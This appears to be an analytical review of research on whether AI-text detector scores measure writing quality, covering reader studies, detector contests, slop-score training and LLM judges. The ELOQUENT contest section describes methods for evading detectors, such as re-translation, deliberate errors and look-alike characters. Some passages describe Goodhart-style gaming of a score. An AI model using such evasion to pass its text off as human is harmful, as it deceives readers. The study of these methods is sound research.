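Part of the rise in detectability probably came from length, since both detectors generally did better on longer texts. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the original model replied only that sandy soil is suitable, while the later versions wrote several lines. The detectors also had to distinguish answers to general requests from human answers to biomedical questions, so differences in subject could have affected every AUROC in the table. But this problem was the same for all three versions, so it is less likely to explain the increase from one to the next.

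For question answering, however, RLHF didn't clearly make the text better or easier to detect. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.91 for the original model to 0.84 after RLHF, while GPTZero's rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then fell back to 0.72. The answers' single-word overlap with reference answers dropped from 0.194 to 0.179, and their BERTScore stayed at about 0.80. Xu and Zubiaga's overall conclusion that RLHF improves text but makes it easier to detect therefore depends mainly on the instruction-following task.

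### Fifty authors imitated by people and by models

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) collected much better evidence about readers for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked people and language models to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie.

The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each author, three of them each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words, working from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the new excerpt should contain. They had no time limit and received $75 per excerpt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and also wrote 150 excerpts in total.

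For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate copy of the model further on each author's work. They bought each author's books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. Each copy then learned to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. The researchers left out the passage that the imitators had to recreate. Each of the 30 models produced one excerpt, which the researchers paired with all three human imitations of the same author.

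Readers saw one human and one machine excerpt without being told which was which. For quality, they chose the one they thought was better written. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt they thought was closer to it. The 28 writers served as trained readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers, all with college degrees, came from an online research platform. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgements.

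The main results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI excerpt 75% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 3 and the odds of choosing the human one are 1/3. The odds ratio in this study divides the AI excerpt's odds by the human excerpt's, which gives 9. If p is the share of choices that go to the AI excerpt,

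odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human excerpt. Because of the square, preferences look stronger as odds ratios than as percentages. The table gives both. Chakrabarty and colleagues report the percentages for fine-tuned text, and those for prompted text follow from the formula.

| AI text and readers | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI chosen | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI chosen |
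|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, trained readers | 0.16 | 29% | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted, general readers | 1.06 | 51% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, trained readers | 8.16 | 74% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, general readers | 16.65 | 80% | 5.42 | 70% |

Trained readers clearly preferred the human excerpts to prompted AI text. General readers were evenly split on style and preferred the AI text for quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text for both style and quality.

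Fine-tuning changed detectability just as sharply. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one of 30) and none of the human ones. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

The reversal among trained readers was real but modest for quality. The odds ratio was 1.87, with a 95% interval of 1.16 to 3.02, so the AI excerpt's true share of their choices could plausibly be from 52% to 63%. Their preference was much stronger on style, which makes sense because the models had trained on an author's complete works, while the human imitators had 20 sample passages.

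### Why expert and general readers disagreed

The trained readers' comments show what they disliked in the prompted text. One task was to imitate Tony Tulathimutte's account of a man who comes out to his family, friends and colleagues by email. GPT-4o compared the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle and the email's possible subject lines to tarot cards. Three trained readers criticised the overblown imagery and chose the human version. When three readers compared that human version with the fine-tuned model's, all three chose the model's and praised its distinctive voice.

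The imitations of Han Kang differ in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a winter night as "like a blade of ice pressed against her spine". The fine-tuned model wrote that "once it got dark the room was piteously cold".

General readers seem to have minded such imagery less, and Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that they may have paid more attention to grammar, clarity and flow. As support, the researchers cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text. That is close to the result in the study, where general readers judging quality chose prompted AI text 57% of the time.

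Trained readers also agreed with one another more than general readers did, as measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. For ratings of the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. For text generated after fine-tuning, it rose to 0.67 among trained readers but only to 0.12 among general readers.

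General readers can have a real overall preference even when their agreement with each other is low. If 57% of readers preferred the AI excerpt in each pair, two readers would often disagree, but the overall preference would still be clear with enough judgements. One general reader's choice is a poor guide to another's, though, so a developer who wanted to use such ratings to rank individual texts would need many readers for each.

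The trained readers may have agreed partly because they recognised machine prose and marked it down. The correlation between their judgements of style and quality was 0.64 for prompted text and fell to 0.39 after fine-tuning. For general readers it fell less, from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues think signs of AI writing had lowered the trained readers' opinion of both style and quality.

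### What the detector score predicted

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether Pangram's AI score predicted which excerpts readers would choose. For prompted text, the score strongly predicted trained readers' choices. Raising the AI score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds that they would choose an excerpt by 0.16 for style (exp(−1.85)) and by 0.13 for quality (exp(−2.01)).

These two numbers are the same as the odds ratios for prompted AI text against human text because Pangram scored most human excerpts 0 and most prompted AI excerpts 1. Its score was almost a label for who had written the excerpt, so the analysis largely repeats the finding that trained readers preferred the human excerpts. It can't show much about whether they preferred less detectable AI excerpts to more detectable ones, which is the comparison that matters for a training reward.

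Among general readers, the combined effect of a higher AI score multiplied the odds of choosing an excerpt for quality by exp(0.60) = 1.82, which again equals the odds ratio for AI text. For the same excerpts and the same detector, a high AI score predicted approval by general readers and rejection by the other group.

Trained readers no longer disfavored excerpts with high AI scores once the model was fine-tuned. But Pangram flagged only one of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts as AI-generated, so there was little detectable text from which to estimate a penalty.

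The researchers used mediation analysis to find out why trained readers had rejected detectable text. This method estimates how much of the link between two things a third accounts for. For example, if the link between AI score and rejection became 20% weaker after controlling for clichés, clichés would mediate 20% of it. The researchers counted clichés by having Claude Opus 4.1 list candidates in each excerpt. Two of the researchers then checked the list separately and kept only the phrases both considered clichés.

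For prompted text, the density of clichés mediated 16.4% of the link, and clichés and two other stylistic features together mediated 25.4%. The researchers' measures of style therefore didn't account for about three quarters of the link. Trained readers may have been responding to faults that are harder to count, such as explaining too much or ending on a neat summary, both of which they mentioned in their comments.

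For fine-tuned text, clichés mediated 1.3% of the link, not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the three features together mediated −3.2%. These percentages mean little because the penalty they should explain had disappeared. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that readers' preferences reversed because fine-tuning removed detectable quirks such as clichés. The mediation results are consistent with clichés playing a part, but are too small to account for a change from 27% to 58%. Mediation analysis also can't prove that clichés caused the rejections, since excerpts with many clichés may have had other weaknesses too.

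### Training on books instead of a detector score

Fine-tuning on passages by accomplished authors made the text both harder to detect and more popular. The training used no detector scores, so this result doesn't show that lower detectability improved the writing. The fine-tuning could have improved the models' prose and, separately, replaced the assistant style that detectors recognise.

The general readers provide the best evidence against the simple explanation. They hadn't penalised detectable text before, so the lifting of a penalty can't explain why the AI text's share of their choices for quality rose from 57% to 70%. Something else about the fine-tuned excerpts must have appealed to them.

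The results for individual authors also fit poorly with the idea that text improves because it passes a detector. Almost all the fine-tuned excerpts passed, but the change in readers' preference for the AI text varied widely. When fine-tuning replaced prompting, the share of quality judgements favouring the AI text rose for 24 of the 30 authors. The changes ranged from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 46, with a median rise of 13. Each author's result after fine-tuning depends on a single machine excerpt, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

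The study changed several other things along with detectability. All the fine-tuned excerpts came from GPT-4o, while the prompted ones came from three models. The researchers generated a new excerpt when one left out required content or copied the original passage. They also used ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical errors in the fine-tuned excerpts before readers saw them. These steps probably made the excerpts better. The editing didn't cause Pangram to classify them as machine-written, even though an assistant model did it.

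Some of the quality may also have come from phrases in the authors' own books. In each excerpt by a fine-tuned model, between 0% and 10.2% of the words belonged to phrases that also appeared in the author's books, although some of those words were in the instructions as well. The human excerpts were imitations too, by writers early in their careers. Readers never compared the quality of the models' prose with that of the authors' own, so the study doesn't show that the models wrote as well as those authors.

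By contrast, readers in Nicks and colleagues' experiment liked a model's text less after the model was trained on a detector's score. That experiment also used a weaker model and much shorter passages, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the training target. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model, one on good books and the other on a detector's score, until both were equally hard to detect, and then have the same readers judge their writing.

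The choice of books probably affected readers' preferences more than Pangram's results. Pangram flagged none of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's audit, not even the résumés and reviews. A model that closely imitated dull human writing would therefore probably pass too, but readers would have no reason to prefer its text.

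## Detector-like scores as yardsticks in practice

Having readers compare excerpts directly, as in the fifty-author study, takes hundreds of people and thousands of judgements. Some researchers and developers use an easier method, measuring progress by how well text evades detectors or how rarely it shows the habits of AI prose.

### A contest scored by detectors

ELOQUENT is an annual lab that tests the quality of language models through shared tasks, in which the organisers compare different teams' results on the same problem. In its Voight-Kampff task, teams try to produce text that detectors take for human writing. The organisers design their tasks to keep human effort in assessment low where possible (*ELOQUENT Lab at CLEF 2026*, 2026). Detectors suit that aim because they can score hundreds of texts without a human reader.

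The lab's own idea of quality is much broader and includes truthfulness, relevance, reasoning and cultural fit. Other tasks test some of these, but Voight-Kampff tests only how human the text looks. NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing an evaluation that also links quality with seeming human. Teams submit models that can produce "high-quality text content", and other teams use those models to write text that passes for human.

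For ELOQUENT's 2025 contest, the organisers chose 22 human-written passages of 350 to 700 words and had ChatGPT summarise the content, genre and tone of each. Teams saw only the summaries, and their systems wrote a text of about 500 words from each. The organisers then sent the results to PAN, a partner lab whose contestants build detectors. ELOQUENT scores a system by how often the detectors classify its texts as human-written, and its task page mentions no separate score for quality.

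Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, report the scores as the inverse of C@1, a measure of accuracy that gives partial credit when a detector leaves a text undecided:

C@1 = (c + u × c/n) / n

Here n is the number of texts, c is the number classified correctly and u is the number left undecided. The winning score of 0.626 means the detectors were wrong about roughly 63% of the texts. The table lists six of the ten entries.

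| Entry | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, with deliberate flaws | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.626 |
| Translation into other languages and back | Qwen3-8B | 0.618 |
| (method not listed) | GPT-2 | 0.477 |
| Look-alike characters | Qwen3-8B | 0.436 |
| Translation, without deliberate flaws | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.280 |
| Writing as an invented persona | Qwen3-8B | 0.083 |

One team entered Qwen3-8B four times, with scores ranging from 0.083 to 0.618, so the ranking reflects the evasion method more than the model. One of those entries, which scored 0.436, replaced letters with characters that look the same, so a human reader would have noticed no difference in the prose. GPT-2, released in 2019, finished ahead of one of the two Claude entries.

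The two Claude entries came from the same team, but one scored more than twice as high as the other and had the highest score in the contest. Vachharajani (2025), in *Literal Re-translation as a Method for AI Text Disguise and Detection Evasion*, explains that this version also had instructions to imitate human imperfections, such as grammatical errors and awkward phrasing. Tommasel and Rodriguez describe the resulting texts as repetitive and ungrammatical, with inconsistent idioms.

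Bevendorff and colleagues called the 2025 scores a considerable improvement on the previous year's and attributed it to entries that deliberately departed from the norm. They also concluded that detectors still recognise machine text quite effectively and that producing truly human-like text "remains an open challenge". These conclusions concern human-likeness, and the organisers didn't claim that the winning texts were well written. They did notice poor quality in some of PAN's other test texts, which they had prepared with the paraphraser DIPPER. Its output contained long runs of blank space and punctuation, and sometimes included what looked like random tokens.

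The human passages also show how little a detector's verdict depends on merit. According to the organisers, every detector accepted the two scam letters among the sources as human. Most detectors gave at least some probability of machine authorship to an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and to an introduction to large language models. (The organisers attribute an average error rate of 15% on human texts entirely to these two. That can't be exact, because two texts are only 9% of 22.)

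### The 2026 winners

In 2026 a lower score was better. Tommasel and Rodriguez, whose entries came sixth and seventh, say the scoring measured how closely each entry resembled the human sources according to the detectors. Their better entry had a mean score of 0.320. It scored lower in 337 of 2,580 comparisons, equal in 432 and higher in 1,811, which presumably means that it looked more machine-like than the source about 70% of the time.

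Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* that their team took the first five places, with scores from 0.144 to 0.308. The winning entry consisted mainly of stream-of-consciousness narratives with hardly any full stops. The researchers had scored candidates in several styles with eight detectors, including two general-purpose language models, and this style gave the best worst-case score for 19 of the 20 topics, all but an essay in music criticism. For those 19, the method imposed a storyteller's voice whether or not the summary called for a story. Detectors don't measure whether a text suits its purpose, and a reader who wanted a plain account of the subject would probably have objected.

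Galat and Rizoiu describe their texts as natural, but they measured naturalness by having language models estimate the probability that a human wrote each text, which is another detector score. Plain text from Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.54, and text in an early-twentieth-century style averaged 0.50. With 40 judgements for each, a difference that small could easily be chance. Text made with the 2025 winner's method averaged 0.30, so the flaws that had helped text evade the contest's detectors made it look less human to the language models.

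The choice of detector could also reverse the ranking of styles. Galat and Rizoiu tested Claude's texts on three detectors trained on PAN's 2025 data, and on a fourth that they had retrained on their own machine texts, with passages from old books among its human examples.

| Style | Passed the detectors trained on 2025 data | Passed the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| "Caveman" English | 93% | 0% |
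| Imitation of Borges | 37% | 10% |
| Imitation of W. G. Sebald | 9% | 80% |
| Early-twentieth-century prose | 5% | 66% |

If a developer used these scores to measure quality, caveman English would rank as Claude's best style by the first column and its worst by the second. The retrained detector also did not predict the contest results well. It caught almost all text made with the 2025 winner's method, but an entry that seems to bear that method's name came third in 2026.

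### Counting AI habits

A count of AI habits is easier to inspect than a detector's score, because anyone can see which phrases raised it. Kannike (2026), in *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, describes using such a count to train a small assistant model on a laptop. The slop score comes from Kannike's own style guide, which lists habits such as em dashes, "it's not X, it's Y", lists of three and words like "delve". Each habit h has a weight w, and for a text of N words

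slop score = 1,000 × Σ (wₕ × number of times habit h occurs) / N

Human writing usually scores under 15. On 40 test prompts, covering ten topics in four genres, the original model averaged 121.

Kannike used the score to select training examples. A teacher, which was the same model with extra instructions and some changes to its internal workings, answered 288 other prompts. A filter kept the answers that had low slop scores and passed checks for broken output. Kannike then trained the model to produce answers like these without the extra instructions, which reduced the model's score to about 20. For a second round, Kannike built a better teacher from the improved model, and the score fell to 9.9, with 80% of answers in the human range.

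The second-round model wrote badly. When asked for an opinion piece on a company's new customer database, it produced a dry report with no opinion. When asked for a blog post about moving house, it told the story of a family whose apartment had a leak. Its article on houseplants cited a study that didn't exist. The model also joined clauses with ", which" or ", so" 28 times as often as before.

None of these faults raised the slop score, because the style guide didn't list them. The new tic came from Kannike's instructions to the teacher, which recommended joining sentences with words such as "which" and "so". Two rounds of imitation amplified the habit, and the filter didn't remove it. One experimental teacher got an even lower score of 9.5 with text that had no capital letters and wandered off topic.

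Kannike then added a second filter, a set of rules that test whether each answer suits its prompt. Opinion pieces must take a side near the start, personal reflections must use the first person, emails must begin with a greeting, and every answer must be close to the requested length. Other rules count occurrences of the new tic and of invented studies or percentages. In the third round, the teacher's instructions put the task first, and the teacher wrote three answers to each prompt. About 30% of the answers passed every check, which left 161 for training.

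| Version | Slop score | Did what the prompt asked | ", which" and ", so" per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 121 | 78% | about 0.05 |
| Second round | 9.9 | 60% | 1.4 |
| Released version | 12.5 | 80% | 0.3 |

By the slop score alone, the second-round model was the best of the three, a small instance of Goodhart's law. But the difference between 9.9 and 12.5 may be noise. Kannike measured the released model in two technical forms and got 10.2 and 12.5, a gap the report attributes to random variation in the answers. The score is precise enough to show a fall from 121 to about 12, but not to choose between versions already close to the human range.

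The evidence for the repair has limits too. The 80% figure comes from the same kind of rules used to select the training answers, so the model may have learned to satisfy the rules without becoming equally good at the tasks. It correctly answered all 30 questions in a factual quiz. But Kannike describes its voice as flat and says that it still invents names and places, because every round had rewarded concrete detail. Its answers also tend to exceed the requested length. One person designed the score, wrote the checks and read the results, and no blind readers have compared the versions.

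Reducing a model's AI habits doesn't always reduce the quality of its writing. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, reports that one training method removed 90% of these habits while performance on mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing tests stayed the same or improved. A more common method, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, removed fewer habits and clearly harmed writing quality and lexical diversity. The damage therefore depends on how a model learns to avoid the habits, as well as on which habits the score counts.

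### Judges that prefer machine prose

Rules can't judge prose, so Kannike also read a sample of the answers. Larger projects often use a language model for this. In September 2026, researchers at Meta tested whether these models recognise expert writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes how they removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement. A judge model then compared the two versions in both orders, to cancel out any tendency to favour whichever came first. Early replacements were two or three times as long as the originals, so in the main tests they had to be within about 15% of the original length.

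Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, which served as both writers and judges, preferred the machine version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for each section, the machine version scored higher every time. According to Meta, these rubrics tended to penalise experts for deliberate omissions and reward breadth and surface fluency. A model trained on such a judge's scores would learn to write more of the prose that the judge already overrates.

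Some of the replacements may have been better than the originals, so the percentages aren't pure error rates. But the researchers took the expert sections as their standard and revised the instructions for writing rubrics until those sections scored higher. They first tried this on 52 sections from 13 papers. On the five papers held back for validation, the expert sections trailed by 4.2 points before the revisions and led by 2.76 after seven rounds.

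They then trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the new rubrics, using 2,243 sections from 561 papers. A larger Qwen model graded the outputs during training, and GPT-5.6 graded the final results. The method and tasks match those of *Aligning Autoresearch*, and the scores show more clearly how uneven the gains were. On a scale where human writing gets 10, the trained model scored 9.60 for paper sections on the least favourable of three rubrics. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model got 6.8. For Wikipedia sections, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 7.9. Meta partly blames the limits of the judge used in training.

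The human evidence consists of 38 blind judgements. Researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times out of 18. Readers of stories preferred the trained model 19 times out of 20. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with so few judgements. If the judgements were independent, the 95% intervals would run from 65% to 99% for papers and from 75% to nearly 100% for stories. But both tests compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so they can't confirm that the trained model writes nearly as well as the experts.

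Meta's rubrics share a weakness with detectors. The procedure treats the human version as better in every pair, so it would revise the rubrics to favour an expert's section even when that section was weaker. Unlike with a detector, people can read the criteria and remove any that make no sense. Novaknown's account gives no detector scores for the trained model, so it is unclear whether text that did better on the rubrics was also harder to detect.

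Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has described training its model Kimi K2 with the model itself as a judge. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers against three rubrics. One covered the main behaviours Moonshot wanted, and another favoured concise but complete answers. Moonshot first prepared the model for judging by training it on open and in-house preference data. Meta's results suggest that a model which grades its own answers may reward its own mannerisms.

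### Rewards learned from expert edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish*, built a reward model from trained writers' edits of machine-written prose. They used 1,282 machine-written paragraphs, each paired with an expert's edited version, and both versions had quality scores from 1 to 10. The model learned to predict which version was better and what score each deserved. Both versions cover the same content, and most of the edited text is usually still machine-written, so the labels depend much less on authorship than a detector's do.

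The researchers tested this reward model, Pangram and several language models on 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections. The table shows how often each agreed with the human preference; guessing would agree 50% of the time. Experts judged the first four collections, and members of the public judged the last.

| Judge | Human against machine | Long stories, mixed pairs | Machine drafts and expert edits | Human against human | Machine against machine | Average |
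|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 99.8% | 80.6% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| Pangram | 100% | 72.6% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

Experts preferred the human text in every pair in the first column, but GPT-4o chose the machine text in 92.5% of them. Five worked examples raised its accuracy to 39.5%, still worse than guessing. The paper also reports that a language model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature. OpenAI's later model o3 matched the experts' choices in the first column much more often than GPT-4o, but Meta found that some newer models still preferred machine prose.

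On average, Pangram judged writing quality more accurately than any of the general-purpose models, although it wasn't trained to do so. But its advantage came from pairs with one human-written and one machine-written text. In the last three columns, it averages 51%. When both texts are human-written, its scores are usually almost the same, and the researchers broke ties at random. Pangram's high average therefore doesn't show that it could pick the better of two drafts by the same model.

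Chakrabarty and colleagues tested their own reward model on that task. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models trained on expert edits then revised each draft 20 times. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a random revision and the revision that the reward model scored highest, with three writers judging each set. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the original.

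Writers also agreed with the reward model more often when the difference in reward was larger. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. The reward model is therefore more useful for rejecting clearly weak drafts than for choosing between similar ones. Choosing among 20 revisions is also fairly light optimisation, so the test doesn't show how good the writing would be after a model had trained against this reward for many rounds.

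The reward model matched public votes on pairs of machine texts only 51% of the time, and the other judges did little better. Expert edits may be a poor guide to what the public likes, since general readers in the fifty-author study also disagreed with trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the public votes may also be noisier.

The reward model also had trouble with very good human writing, because it had learned only from machine paragraphs and their edited versions. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, each scored 7.5. After retraining, excerpts by award-winning authors had a median score of 8.9, while the medians for language models given short prompts ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. Most of the 50 authors in that test hadn't contributed training paragraphs, so the model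 had learned more than the styles of five writers. But the researchers scored the added paragraphs by who wrote them, without anyone judging each paragraph.

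## The arguments for and against detectability as a measure of quality

Detectors are trained to predict whether a human or a machine wrote a text, so using their scores to measure quality assumes that machine authorship and bad writing usually go together. This assumption is most plausible when the features that mark a text as machine-written are themselves faults.

### Signs of machine authorship that may also be faults

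Detectors respond to habits that models repeat. Chakrabarty (2026), in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, singles out one such habit, the trailing phrase that adds an unnecessary second action or detail to a sentence, such as "closing the door with a soft click". The trained readers in the fifty-author study tended to reject the excerpts that Pangram flagged.

Readers who dislike such phrases may just be tired of machine prose. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for a fault that depends less on taste. They collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models and counted features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty. These included stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), relative clauses without "that", and inanimate subjects with verbs that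 normally need a living one, such as a program that "swallows" an error.

All nine of the most capable models used more of these lifeless subjects and more rare word sequences than people did in comparable writing. Most also stacked more nouns in conversation. To check whether the content required such wording, the researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which made most of the features rarer. Translation tends to flatten any text, but that probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because the output of older Llama models changed much less.

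In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested a possible cause by training a small model to describe events in sentences and penalising it for length. With no KL penalty, any length penalty made the model leave out an optional "that" over 98% of the time, whereas people include or omit the word depending on context. The model also left out "that" in constructions that weren't part of this training. Some habits in machine-written text may therefore come from training that rewards brevity or correct answers without regard to readers, and removing those habits could make the text easier to read.

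But a detector may not penalise the habits that make reading harder. The Llama assistant that Clark and colleagues tested was among the models closest to student essays on several of their measures, yet Pangram easily recognised text from a closely related Llama assistant in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Perplexity detectors could even make one of the problems worse, because a model trained to evade them might use more rare word sequences, which these models already overuse. (The effect isn't certain, because a phrase can be rare in a reference collection and still be predictable to a language model.)

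Developers can also reduce these features without a detector. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, eight of them with clearly separated intervals. Clark and colleagues counted features but didn't test comprehension, so it is unknown how much easier readers find the newer model's writing.

### Low cost and biased judges

Detectors are much cheaper than human readers. The Decoder reports that in Jabarian and Imas's audit, Pangram cost an average of $0.0228 for each AI text it correctly identified. A detector also applies the same standard to every text, whereas general readers in the fifty-author study often disagreed with one another.

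A detector's verdict on the same text can change, though. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* (Requarth, 2026) describes how James Taranto of *The Wall Street Journal* rechecked three opinion pieces that researchers had flagged using Pangram. The researchers' database listed two as mixed and one as AI. Pangram's website classified one as human, one as mixed and one as AI, and no piece got the same verdict as in the database. An update to the detector might explain the difference, so a developer comparing models over several months would need to use the same version throughout. Even a stable score would measure authorship rather than quality.

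Another argument is that a detector could offset AI judges that favour machine prose. Suppose a judge's score is

J = Q + b × M

where Q is the text's true quality, M is its AI score and b is the judge's bias towards machine prose. Subtracting c × M leaves Q + (b − c) × M, which equals the true quality only if c = b. If c is too large, the combined score penalises good machine writing for its origin.

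A developer needs human quality ratings to estimate the judge's bias, b, and could use those ratings to correct or retrain the judge directly. The bias also varies between models. GPT-4o strongly preferred machine prose in the tests of expert preference, while o3's choices usually matched the experts'. The bias may even depend on what the judge is told about a work's origin. In *Writing Quality After AI*, the writer Sam Rogers recounts that a colleague showed ChatGPT and Claude a real Monet labelled as AI-generated, and both called it soulless. That is only an anecdote about a painting, but if a judge's bias does change with the label, no fixed correction could cancel it.

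The correction also does little when M is nearly the same for every text. Pangram scores most drafts by the same assistant close to 1, so subtracting c × M would lower the judge's scores for those drafts by about the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

### Sameness across many texts

A phrase that seems fresh in one text can seem stale to someone who has read a thousand texts. Clark and colleagues cite a coding session in which Opus 5 wrote that every test "was verified red against the original". The odd phrase "verified red" might pass as a vivid choice, but the model used it four times in that conversation. A detector trained on a large collection of machine texts can pick up repetition that no single reader would notice.

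Occasional errors also matter less when a developer averages over many texts. Requarth considers Pangram's studies of newspapers and peer reviews credible for this reason, while warning against using the same tool to accuse individual writers. (After talking to independent researchers, Requarth added a correction accepting that Pangram is also quite accurate on single texts written entirely by a major model.)

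Two collections may, however, differ in ways unrelated to style, such as a website's formatting. For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) assembled 1,882 Russian texts by people and models. The source of each text alone was enough to separate the human texts from the model texts almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0000.

Developers can measure sameness more directly by comparing a model's texts with each other. This would reveal whether a model had replaced its old stock phrases with a new one, even if the detector never flagged the new phrase.

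### Good machine writing and weak human writing

The most basic objection is that who wrote a text doesn't determine how good it is. Rogers calls provenance and quality "two different variables", since a person can write thousands of empty words and a model can help turn a difficult idea into a clear paragraph. Whitcomb (2026) defends the Pangram detector in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* but accepts that a masterpiece by a machine would still be a masterpiece.

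Pangram's design supports the objection. In *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025), the company's co-founder explains that the matched texts in its training data also share a writing level, to make the detector "invariant to irrelevant features" such as topic, writing level and tone. If this works perfectly, the detector's score contains no information about writing level.

A detector's verdict on the prose also doesn't establish who supplied the ideas. Desai and colleagues treat authorship of the prose and the source of the ideas as separate questions, and they didn't score Pangram on texts that express human ideas in AI prose. A scientist's original argument could be valuable even if a model wrote every sentence of it.

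Weak human writing also passes. Clark and colleagues compared the models only with essays graded 5 or 6 out of 6 in PERSUADE, a collection of student essays. Pangram says that its detector flagged none of the 25,996 essays in the whole collection, which would mean that the worst essays got the same verdict as the best. Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, finds this result suspicious because perfect results often mean that something went wrong with a test, such as test data leaking into training.

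Professional editing provides a more direct test. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions corrected by native-speaking editors. If editing improves a paper and detectability tracks quality, detectors should flag the edited version less often. On papers written before ChatGPT, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% after editing, but another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The researchers didn't collect quality ratings, and one of them works for the editing company, but it seems unlikely that both detectors were tracking the same improvement.

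The best defense of detectability is that a measure of quality only has to correlate with quality. Much machine text online may be poor because the people who publish it put in little effort, and a detector can identify that text. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, makes a similar point in Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026): "If you're not going to bother writing your newsletter, why should I read it?"

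A poor detector score may be a good reason for a reader to skip a newsletter, because it can indicate that little effort went into the writing. But the score stops indicating effort when a developer trains a model to pass the detector, because it improves without anyone putting more thought into what the model writes.

### Verdicts that change with the excerpt

In July 2026 an accuser told the essayist Freddie deBoer that Pangram had flagged part of one of his old posts as AI-written. deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, says that he never uses AI to write or edit. He ran the text through the detector at three lengths:

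| Text | Pangram's verdict |
|---|---|
| Whole essay, about 5,000 words | 100% human |
| One section of that essay, about 300 words | 100% AI |
| Pieces of that section | 100% human |

The percentages are shares of the text, not levels of confidence, so the first two verdicts contradict each other. An essay that contains 300 machine-written words can't be entirely human. deBoer also found that he could change the verdict on a passage by changing the text around it. AI text could pass as human when placed inside human text, and human text could be classified as AI when inside AI text.

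In Pangram's defence, a longer text gives a detector more evidence, so some disagreement between a part and the whole is normal. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* says the tool works best on texts of more than a couple of hundred words. For texts of 50 to 99 words, Whitcomb cites the company's false positive rate of about 0.02% and miss rate of about 1.5%. deBoer's examples show that contradictions occur, but not how often, because he chose striking ones.

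If a detector's score is supposed to measure quality, even rare contradictions matter. A paragraph's score can change when someone copies it out of an essay, though the writing is the same. In training, a model could also raise its score by changing a text's length or mixing styles, without improving any of the sentences.

Formatting can have a similar effect. In one of Kirichenko's tests, removing emphasis marks without changing the wording turned a confident verdict of machine into one of human. Kirichenko also had models do the same tasks under differently worded instructions, then scored the results in four ways. Three scores moved towards human and the fourth towards machine, so a developer choosing between the sets of instructions would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the score used.

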